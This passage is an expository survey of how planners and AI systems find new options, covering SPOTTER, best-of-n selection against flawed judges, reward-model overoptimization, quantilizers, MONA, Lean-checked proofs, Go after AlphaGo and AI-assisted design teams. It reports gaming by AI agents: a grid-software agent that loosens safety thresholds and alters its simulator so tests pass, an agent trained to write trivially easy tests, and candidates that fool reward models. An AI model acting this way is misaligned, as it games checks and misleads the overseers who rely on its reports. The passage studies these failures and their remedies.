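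The robot cannot run this procedure itself, because the procedure requires a full description of the world and the robot has only its subdomain. The robot can establish that its known actions are not enough, but it cannot tell from this whether an action is missing or the goal is impossible.

The definition also leaves open how the robot should find what it lacks, an objection Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022) raise in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field. In their example, a robot must leave a small room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses a switch. The robot knows how to push a box onto empty squares, but not that it can leave the box on the switch. It might discover this in a room of nine squares by pushing the box around at random, but that would take far too long in a large environment.

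### SPOTTER: learning a missing planning operator

*SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2021) combines a symbolic planner with reinforcement learning and uses the planner's knowledge to direct the search. The planner works with operators, which are actions described by their preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and their effects. To pick up a key, for instance, the agent must have free hands and be next to the key.

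The test uses a grid with two rooms and a locked door between them. In the first puzzle, SPOTTER must fetch a key and open the door, which it can nearly always do by planning alone. In the second, a ball blocks the door. SPOTTER can pick the ball up and put it down, but its description of putting things down does not specify whether the door will be clear afterwards. The planner therefore has no operator for moving the ball out of the way and finds no plan.

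SPOTTER then moves more or less at random, using basic moves such as turning and stepping forward. After each move, it checks whether the planner could reach the goal from the new position. Eventually it happens to shift the ball, and the planner finds a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, use the key. SPOTTER works backwards through these steps to find the conditions the plan depends on, such as an unblocked door, and makes them a subgoal. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that reaches the subgoal reliably. When the policy's average value from some set of starting conditions exceeds 0.9, SPOTTER adds a new operator with those conditions as its preconditions.

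Sarathy and colleagues ran SPOTTER 10 times, for 20,000 episodes on the second puzzle and 10,000 on each of the others. They compared it with three versions of Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action in each state. One version had only the basic moves, and the other two also had SPOTTER's ready-made high-level actions. SPOTTER earned more reward and learned faster than all three, which needed 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes before their performance levelled off. In the third puzzle, the goal was a square in the far room, with the ball still in the way. SPOTTER solved it with the operator it already had, without further learning.

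Given enough time, though, the Q-learning systems overtook SPOTTER on each puzzle, because dividing a task into subgoals is not always the most efficient approach. SPOTTER's advantages are speed and an operator it can reuse.

That operator can be very narrow at first. One example has more than 100 preconditions, most about which objects are in the room or in front of the robot, and it applies only when the robot is holding the key. In a longer run of 50,000 episodes, one learner produced 9,049 versions of its operator. Later versions generally had fewer preconditions, and by episode 30,000 they had made almost all the earlier ones redundant. A planner that adopts a new action as soon as it works may therefore get a version that applies in few situations. Even a good version depends on the layout and would fail if the door moved by one square.

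### What starts the search

SPOTTER looks for a new operator only when planning or execution fails. In the first puzzle it has a working plan, so it doesn't search for a better way to open the door. A delivery planner built like this would keep sending vans through the town centre without looking for an alternative such as a drone. URMAX explores even when the current plan works, because a better action may exist. It can find the drone, but it also spends time searching when no action is missing. The tolerant expert is a middle case, since it reveals a new action only if the planner's results are poor enough.

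The two approaches also differ in when they stop. SPOTTER's learning procedure continues until it reaches a state from which the planner can find a plan, and it has no way to stop if the goal is impossible. URMAX has a limit for each state, but only because someone has supplied a discovery probability. A planner that has failed to find a plan could also use such an estimate, at least to decide when to ask a person for help.

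In *Automatic Extension of a Symbolic Mobile Manipulation Skill Set*, Förster, Ott and colleagues start a search when the robot has no plan and also when a plan that looked sound fails during execution. Their robot has four skills: navigating, grasping, placing and moving an object. Putting a cup in a closed drawer takes eight steps, but the search only has to find "move drawer" and "place cup" because the planner fills in the rest. Compared with a standard tree search, this approach had a 29% higher success rate on average and took 68% less time.

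However, an agent cannot tell from a failed step alone why it failed. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cannot reach a table because a door is shut. The paper's system stops assuming that the robot can reach the table, but still assumes that it can reach the chair or the kitchen until experience shows otherwise. It also rewards the robot for entering situations whose outcome it predicts badly, so the robot explores what it does not yet understand. In a simulated robot-arm task with a series of unexpected changes, the system adapted faster than earlier systems that combine planning and learning.

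### Exploring without changing anything

The MDPU model assumes that exploring doesn't change the planner's state. An unsuccessful attempt can take time or reduce reward, but it cannot move or break anything. This is realistic if exploring means thinking about a chess position. It is also realistic for the walking robot, which fell over only in simulation. Förster and colleagues likewise tested new sequences of skills in a physics simulator, though a simplified one in which the robot jumped straight to its destination instead of driving there.

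SPOTTER explores by acting, and it found its operator by picking things up and putting them down. This was safe because every episode began with a fresh room. A real robot that drops the only key down a drain has changed the problem and may have made the goal unreachable. URMAX's count of attempts doesn't reflect this risk, so a planner whose trials can do lasting damage also needs a way to tell which of them are safe.

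## Picking the best of many candidates with an imperfect judge

At the paper mill, a new cutting pattern could never make the best plan worse, because the planner counted rolls exactly. Most planners have no exact measure. A language model can write a hundred delivery plans without trying any of them, but the judge that chooses among them makes mistakes.

The simplest way to pick from many candidates is best-of-n sampling. A model generates n candidate answers to the same request, a judge scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The judge is often a reward model, a neural network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Raising n widens the search without retraining, since 1,000 attempts will probably produce some plans that the model would rarely write in ten.

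### The optimizer's curse

Suppose each candidate's true value is drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the judge's score is that value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The errors average zero over all candidates but are positive on average among the top scorers, because a high score usually reflects both a high true value and a positive error. Since value and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half the score on average, so a candidate with a score of s has an average true value of s/2.

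With 10 candidates, the winner's score averages about 2.18 and its true value about 1.09. With 1,000 candidates, the averages are about 4.58 and 2.29. The longer search is still worthwhile because it more than doubles the winner's true value, but it also more than doubles the overestimate, from 1.09 to 2.29.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It occurs even with a few options. If three options are all worth zero and the errors are standard normal, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives 0.54, instead of 0.22, for true values one unit apart. In that case, the decision maker picks the best option 73%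 of the time.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with what the decision maker knew beforehand. In the normal example, this means multiplying each score by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)), where V is the true value and E the error. With equal variances, this halves every score. The winner stays the same, but the planner has a realistic estimate of its value to weigh against the effort of searching further.

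The adjustment can also change the choice if the judge is more accurate about some options than others. Suppose a new van route scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a drone scores 3 with an error variance of 1. If the true values of both come from the standard normal distribution, the route is worth 2/1.25 = 1.6 on average and the drone 3/2 = 1.5, so the planner should choose the route. Unfamiliar options will often need a larger adjustment, as the drone does here, because a judge usually has less experience with them.

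### When a few candidates fool the judge

Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 fools the judge completely and outscores every normal candidate. The chance that a batch includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 candidates and 63% for 1,000. The table shows how this affects the winner's average value.

| Candidates | Winner's value if nothing fools the judge | Chance that a fooling candidate wins | Average value if fooling candidates are worth 0 | Average value if they are worth −10 |
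|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 | −5.5 |

If the fooling candidates are no worse than a random pick, the average value peaks at about 1.6 with roughly 130 candidates, then falls. If they do real damage, even 100 candidates is too many. A company that tested the system with 10 candidates per request would see a fooling candidate win only about once in 100 requests, so it could easily miss the problem before raising n to 1,000.

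Errors that aren't all-or-nothing can cause similar trouble if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under the normal distribution. Suppose the judge's error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. True values are still normal, so the best of 1,000 candidates is usually worth only a little over 3. But the largest of 1,000 errors is typically close to 40, and the candidate with that error nearly always gets the highest score, whatever its true value. The true value of the chosen candidate averages about 0.3 with 100 candidates, 0.08 with 1,000 and less than 0.01 with 100,000. A very long search therefore does almost no better than picking a candidate at random.

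Reinforcement learning against such a judge can also fail when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, even with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) for this result.

### Overoptimization of reward models

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models that are now several generations old. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true values. They used 90% of this "gold" model's labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy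 models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then picked answers by proxy score and checked them against the gold model.

The gold score rose at first as n increased, then fell. Gao and colleagues described this with the formula

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the selection moves the output away from the model's usual answers. α represents the initial benefit of selection and β the harm that eventually outweighs it, and both constants depend on the proxy. The formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

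The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. But d grows very slowly, from about 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. If the gain peaks at 100 candidates, the formula implies that losing all of it would take about 5 million. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, because each training step starts from the result of the one before. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score also rose and then fell under reinforcement learning.

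Proxies with more parameters and more training data were more robust. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger model to generate the answers made little difference to when the gold score peaked, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

They also considered why the score falls. The optimizer's curse alone cannot explain the decline, because with normal errors, as in the first example, a higher proxy score always means a higher value on average. They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A planner looking for unusual options is therefore likely to reach the cases where its judge is least reliable.

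The gold model makes the experiment clean but leaves out human mistakes. A human judge may prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, and the gold model would score that preference as correct.

### Choosing the number of candidates

If the true value rises and then falls as n grows, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions, the average true value under best-of-n has at most one turning point. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates that point from a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score.

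They tested this with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and proxies of 44 million parameters, each trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Some proxies learned from data in which 25% of the labels were wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true score rose and then fell as the number of candidates (n) grew, tuning n found the peak. When a proxy's scores always conflicted with the true scores, the best policy was to ignore the proxy.

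Khalaf and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e raised to λ times its score. When λ is zero, the judge's scores have no effect, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. In one test, they made the judge's scores misleading for the top-scoring 5% of 60,000 answers. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. But tuning either method requires true scores, which could come from running a larger and more expensive judge on a sample.

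Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. They prove that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if n is well chosen. Performance can still fall when n is too large, because a judge can be right about nearly all typical pairs but wrong about the few answers it scores highest. They propose a variant that penalises answers the original model was unlikely to write, and prove that its performance does not decline as n grows. This guarantee is useful if improbable answers mostly just fool the judge, but a planner may be running a long search precisely to find good but improbable answers.

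The right n also depends on how much data the judge was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply rapidly diminishing returns from extra data.

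Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model much like the first example, in which a planner chooses among draws from a normal distribution using a limited number of comparisons. The comparisons give no information about candidates left out of them, so beyond some point a longer search adds only candidates the judge cannot tell apart. In this model, n should grow at most roughly in proportion to M. The model largely leaves out real judges' ability to generalise from one answer to another, but its prediction fitted the experiments well. The experiments used labels from a model, so the result still needs testing with human preferences.

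### Why a capable planner may need a limit

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the same reasoning to planners that can achieve almost any outcome. One example is a programming agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acts at random would rarely get a change accepted, so it would do little harm. A very capable agent, rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests, could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. Measured outages would fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rose.

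They prove that a proxy which is safe to maximise without limit must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. The term p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D measures the gap between the lowest acceptable performance and that of an agent maximising an arbitrary goal. If the two performances are 0.5 and 0.01 on a scale where 1 is best, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. If p is one in a trillion, it needs nearly 300 gigabytes.

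The theorem's strength therefore depends on how finely outcomes are divided. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the number of bits would still be enormous for a realistic programming agent. They base this claim on plausible sizes and don't measure it.

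They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, a planner can improve on the best uninformed policy by optimising a proxy only to a limited degree, even if the proxy carries very little information. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but gives no general way to find them.

### Quantilizers

One kind of limit comes with a simple guarantee. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem the quantilizer addresses with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash.

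A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each action was in the base distribution. With q = 1%, each action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before. More generally, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. So for any measure of harm that cannot be negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

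This holds even if the score ignores the harm completely. If human traders cause a crash once in a million decisions, a 1% quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. The designer only needs to know that people rarely make dangerous trades, not which trades are dangerous.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n the model generates, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. A limit of 100 candidates therefore gives the same protection as a 1% quantilizer, although the quantilizer's choice is slightly better on average. In the normal example, it is worth 1.88, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100.

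A quantilizer gives up the very best options, even when the judge is right about them. It also cannot take an action that never appears in the base distribution, so it would hire a drone only if people in its position sometimes did. The guarantee is useless if the base distribution is already risky. For example, if ordinary behaviour causes harm in 1% of decisions, a 1% quantilizer might cause harm every time. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions, because a planner that picks from the top half at each of ten steps can make a particular harmful sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

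### Approving each step

An agent that takes many steps can also learn a trick that isn't visible in any single step. Suppose a programming agent first writes tests and then writes code that must pass them. Careful tests lead to a final reward of 3, and trivially easy ones lead to a reward of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the final reward to the earlier steps, so the agent learns to write easy tests.

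*MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, proposes a different training objective, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. If the overseer gives careful tests 1 and easy tests 0, the agent learns to write careful tests. The later reward of 5 doesn't affect that choice, because the training does not pass it back to the first step.

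The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. This removes its incentive to learn a long strategy that the overseer does not understand, but it also keeps the agent from learning a step that looks pointless to the overseer and would have worked very well. People who screen AI ideas risk losing good ones in the same way. MONA does not stop an agent from fooling the overseer in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they consider single-step tricks easier to deal with.

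### Proofs that a computer can check

A judge that never accepts a wrong answer doesn't need any of these limits. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, comes close. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. It checks a proof no mathematician would have thought of in the same way as a familiar one.

With such a judge, the planner benefits from making more attempts, by the earlier arithmetic. If one attempt in 1,000 is a correct proof, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including one, and 5,000 have a chance of more than 99%. The failed attempts only use computing time. Suppose instead that the judge is a reviewer who approves every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. The reviewer would approve about ten wrong proofs for every correct one, so about 91% of the approved proofs would be wrong.

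Human review is also slow. After an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that such proofs were hard to verify without experts. In August, the company released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, and its model wrote a Lean version of every argument. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Quartz reported that none of the Lean proofs contained "sorry", the word that marks a missing step.

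OpenAI posted a much larger set of results on 6 October 2026, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. Lean would have rejected that step in a complete Lean proof. The three withdrawals are a poor guide to how many of the other manuscripts contain errors, because a day is far too short for experts to read hundreds of research papers.

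Even Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the given statement. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a problem into Lean, the statement may become trivial to prove, and a long search is likely to find the easy proof. So people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a statement and its definitions may fill a page while the proof runs to thousands of lines. Lean also doesn't assess whether a result is interesting, so a planner that counted accepted proofs could raise its score indefinitely by proving theorems nobody wants.

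## Go players and design teams given new options by AI

Lean can check a proof, but most everyday decisions depend on a person's judgement, and that person usually has to think of the options too. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) found that people facing important personal decisions identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and that the ones they missed were on average as good as the ones they thought of.

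### What people leave off their lists

In the first of five studies, about 200 business students listed what they could do to achieve their goals during an internship. They then marked the options they considered relevant on a comprehensive master list. Universität Bayreuth's press release *Entscheiden ohne Tunnelblick* ("Deciding without tunnel vision") reports that the students had thought of only 37% of the options they later marked. Just 44% had thought of the option they later rated best, and 10% had thought of all three of their favourites.

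These results are only a little better than chance. A random 37% of the relevant options would include the best one 37% of the time and all three favourites about 5% of the time. A short list can leave out much better options even if everything on it is decent. If ten options have values drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best is worth 1.54 on average, but the best of four chosen at random from them is worth 1.03.

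The students weren't new to the subject, since all of them, as Siebert and Keeney point out in *Decisions*, had done an internship or were planning one. One question was about an intern who decides halfway through that he wants a permanent job at the company. Most students suggested working longer hours, trying harder or taking on responsibility. Most didn't think of asking the boss what it would take to get the job, and only afterwards saw that this was by far the most promising option.

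The 37% figure depends on how freely the students marked options as relevant, and it is easy to call an option relevant once they see it listed. The 44% figure is less affected by this because it covers only each student's top choice.

The other four studies tested prompts based on people's objectives. Students who had their own objectives clearly in mind thought of twice as many options as students who had not considered them, and the resulting options got higher ratings in 58% of cases. The most effective prompt, a full list of possible objectives with instructions for using them to look for options, raised the number of options by 53%. Giving people more time did not have the same effect. Each objective probably starts a separate search, since "learn a skill" brings different ideas to mind than "get hired".

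Prompts can also make up for a lack of experience. In *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016), Siebert asked people to title an academic paper. Undergraduates prompted with objectives did as well as unprompted graduate and PhD students, though prompts improved the experienced students' titles too.

An AI system could supply the objectives. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Jay Simon and Siebert had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, write objectives for six decisions that experts had already analysed in published papers. They rated each list on nine properties, using a scale from 1 to 7. The lists were easy to understand (median 6.25) but incomplete (2.75) and far too long (2 for conciseness). For example, two lists for evacuating large buildings had 20 objectives each, but neither included the risk to rescuers. Keeney, who wrote the original analysis of that decision,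 thought both lists were better than most people could create, but not good enough for evaluating the alternatives. A flawed list can still be a good prompt for thinking, because an unnecessary objective takes little time to consider.

### Go players after AlphaGo

The students recognised good options as soon as they saw them. But experts may reject a good option because it contradicts what they have learned, and a strong AI system can show them that it works. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol. Lee said AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

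In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move with KataGo, another program stronger than any human. KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns per move, chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning with each of the two moves. The quality score of the player's move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the player's 49%, the player's move scores 97.

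To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier recorded game. They looked only at the first 60 moves and scored each game by subtracting the novel move's number from 60, so a game with its first novel move at move 10 scores 50. More than half of these novel moves came before move 10.

The quality of Go players' moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty had been falling, as expected when each new game has a longer record to differ from, but it also rose sharply after AlphaGo. Before then, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they still scored lower, but by only 0.09 points. Familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11.

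Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left the record, so players could hardly have memorised the right reply, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Those replies improved too.
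- They counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. A player who copied one of those sequences would no longer count as novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together these tests make it very unlikely that memorisation explains everything, but they don't show how many of the new moves were the players' own ideas. A player who had memorised a program's second choice would pass the first test, and 600,000 moves are a small sample of what players could have seen while studying with AI.

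The study is also observational. Strong Go programs became available to all professionals at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them. Anything else that changed professional Go in 2016 and 2017 could also have affected the results. AI is still the most plausible cause of the improvement, because it came after 66 fairly flat years. It is less clear that novelty made the players better. A deeper understanding of the game may have both improved their moves and made them more willing to leave familiar sequences. Shin and colleagues leave this question open.

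Go suits this kind of learning well. The rules determine who has won, players lose only a game if an experiment fails, and they can study a surprising move at length before using it. People at work often have only a few minutes to consider an AI system's suggestions before they have to decide.

### AI before or after a team compares its ideas

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing of AI suggestions matters. In their preregistered experiment, 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university designed products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Each team had 15 minutes to come up with ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 to check the result. Teams could submit more than one proposal. Members communicated by chat, and each could privately consult a language model, DeepSeek V3.2.

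The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of five schedules of access to the model. In one schedule, the team saw a message after every answer warning that the AI might be wrong and that members should discuss its ideas. Four experts then rated the proposals, mainly for originality, without knowing which teams had used AI. A team's creativity score is the average over its proposals.

| Access to AI | Ideas before selection | Proposals submitted | Creativity score | Submitted text that came from the first stage |
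|---|---|---|---|---|
| While finding ideas | 19.8 | 2.87 | 4.88 | 71% |
| While finding ideas, with warning | 13.6 | 2.24 | 4.71 | 51% |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.50 | 4.87 | 32% |
| While selecting | 3.8 | 3.63 | 4.52 | 5% |
| None | 3.9 | 2.10 | 4.39 | 22% |

Teams with early access scored 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher than teams with late access. Both groups had access to the same model for 15 minutes and asked it about the same number of questions. Late access led to 73% more proposals than no AI, but the 0.13-point gain in average creativity was too small to distinguish from chance.

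Early access to the AI gave teams more ideas to choose from but led them to write fewer of their own. The AI supplied more than 18 of the about 20 ideas a team had before selection. These teams wrote down an average of only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI.

Teams with access throughout did as well as those with early access, so using the AI during selection was not harmful in itself. During selection, the teams with access throughout mostly used the AI to develop ideas they already had. Only 11% of their requests at that stage were for new options, compared with 29% among teams that first got the AI during selection. A team with only four ideas has more reason to keep searching, like Weitzman's searcher whose best reward so far is poor.

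This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that timing matters. The experts agreed with one another only modestly. The difference between early and late access is statistically significant under the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers chose in advance, but not under two stricter ones. The AI also had instructions to provide as many ideas as possible in the first stage, but to help refine and screen them in the second. Because selection always began after 15 minutes, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of getting ideas before the comparison from the effect of getting them early in the session.

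### Why late options cost more

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a model in which human and AI ideas are equally good on average. A team thinks of *n* ideas. With early access, the AI adds *a* more, and the team compares them all and keeps the best *k*. With late access, the team keeps the best *k* of its own *n* ideas, then adds *r* of the AI's ideas without comparing them.

Let M(N) be the average quality of the best k out of N ideas, and μ the average quality of all ideas. The team has an amount of time B to develop its proposals and divides it equally. The AI's help with late development is worth an extra β, and h(e) is the improvement a proposal gets from an amount of work e. The advantage of early access over late access is then

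[M(n + a) − M(n)] + r/(k + r) × [M(n) − μ] + [h(B/k) − h((B + β)/(k + r))].

The first term is the benefit of screening a larger pool. If quality follows a standard normal distribution, the best two of 4 ideas average 0.66 and the best two of 20 average 1.64, so this benefit is 0.98.

The second term is the dilution of quality. A late idea that nobody has compared with the others is worth 0 on average. Adding such an idea to two proposals that average 0.66 lowers the average to 0.44, a loss of 0.22.

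The third term is the reduction in development time for each proposal when there are more of them. If 15 minutes of work is split evenly, two proposals get 7.5 minutes each and three get 5. To develop three proposals as fully as two, the AI's help would have to be equivalent to another 7.5 minutes of work.

In the model, a team keeps late ideas without comparing them because comparison takes development time, which becomes more valuable as the deadline approaches. It keeps them rather than discarding them because it expects some credit for each proposal, and the researchers had told the actual teams that quantity would count a little. The chat logs fit this account. Late-access teams submitted 9.6% of the ideas the AI produced for them without mentioning those ideas in the chat, compared with 3.9% for early-access teams.

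The evidence for the three terms is uneven. Huang and colleagues calculated that a pool of 20 ideas instead of 4 should raise creativity by about 0.46 points, close to the 0.49-point difference they observed between teams with early access and teams without AI. The calculation assumes that teams always pick the best ideas, so it is only a rough check. The dilution of quality is harder to see, because late-access teams mostly replaced their own ideas instead of adding to them. Only 11% of the ideas they had before selection survived, compared with 32% in teams without AI. But the experts rated ideas from before selection no higher than later ones, so there is no direct sign that discarding them did harm. Late-access teams' proposals were also no less developed than those of teams without AI, probably because the AI helped write them. Late access therefore seems to hurt mainly because the team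 never had a large pool to choose from.

A team that gets AI late could use it only to develop the proposals it has already chosen, or could compare each new idea with those proposals before adding it. Huang and colleagues recommend both approaches but didn't test either.

### Why language-model judges missed the difference

Ten leading language models also scored the proposals, using the same criteria as the experts. Like the experts, they gave higher scores to teams with AI than to teams without it. But their scores showed practically no difference between early and late access (−0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 in the experts' scores).

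The number of proposals explains a small part of this disagreement. For each extra proposal in a submission, the experts' scores fell by 0.18 points and the models' by 0.06, which favoured the late-access teams. The two panels differed by 0.66 standard deviations on the effect of timing. Adjusting for the number of proposals reduces this to 0.55, and adjusting also for text quality and the share of AI-written text reduces it to 0.46. So most of the disagreement is about the proposals themselves. The experts judged the late ones less original and a poorer fit to the task, and the models did not. The models' scores were consistent with one another, but the models could still share a blind spot. Leaving out the DeepSeek models, which are the most closely related to the AI that helped the teams, made no real difference.

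Whether AI access helps also depends on what the organisation wants. If each proposal earned a bonus of just 0.1 points, late access would score significantly higher than no AI. Late access also raised the rating of a team's best proposal by 0.43 points over no AI, and early access raised it by a further 0.22 points. A company that needs only one good idea could therefore benefit from AI at either stage, if it can tell which proposal is best.

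### When everyone gets the same ideas

Even if AI gives each team more options, society may end up with fewer if every team gets similar suggestions. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment by Lee and Chung in which people who used ChatGPT produced ideas that judges rated as more creative. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas for a toy were unique, compared with 100% of the human ones. The toy task had the most extreme result, but AI ideas are typically less varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human ideas with those from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets, and the AI ideas were less varied in all of them, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations.

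Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how this effect grows as more people use the same AI. One task was to explain why stars are disappearing one by one from the sky. People suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud and aliens draining the stars' energy. The AI's three sample answers all involved dark matter, or something like it, drifting across the galaxy. If a share x of people use the AI, the average difference between two answers is

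D(x) = (1 − x)²D₁ + x²D₂ + 2x(1 − x)D₃,

where D₁ is the average difference between two human answers, D₂ between two AI-assisted answers, and D₃ between one of each.

Suppose D₁ and D₃ are both 0.6 and D₂ is 0.2. Diversity falls only from 0.6 to 0.5 when half the people use the AI, but to 0.2 when everyone does, so a trial with a few users could look harmless. If AI-assisted answers differ more from human answers than human answers do from one another, the first users increase diversity. This may be one reason studies disagree. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) in which seeing AI examples made a group's ideas more diverse.

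The loss of diversity also depends on how people use the AI. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, diversity fell most when people copied the AI's answers. Working with it in smaller steps, or using a mixture of models and personas, preserved more variety. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 writing a sales pitch for a camera. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for originality and half for technical quality. Among those using AI, the originality bonus led to more varied pitches, mainly because people copied less of the AI's text. Stories also varied more with the originality bonus, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both trials, AI users still wrote less varied texts than people working alone. The more experienced AI users relied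 on it more and produced more similar texts.

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) concludes that some of what AI leaves out is good human thinking. The paper also considers whether the missing ideas might be bad, in which case less variety would matter little, and notes that several studies found human ideas to be more varied but lower in rated quality. Losing the good ideas would hurt most where many people work on the same problem and only the best solution counts.

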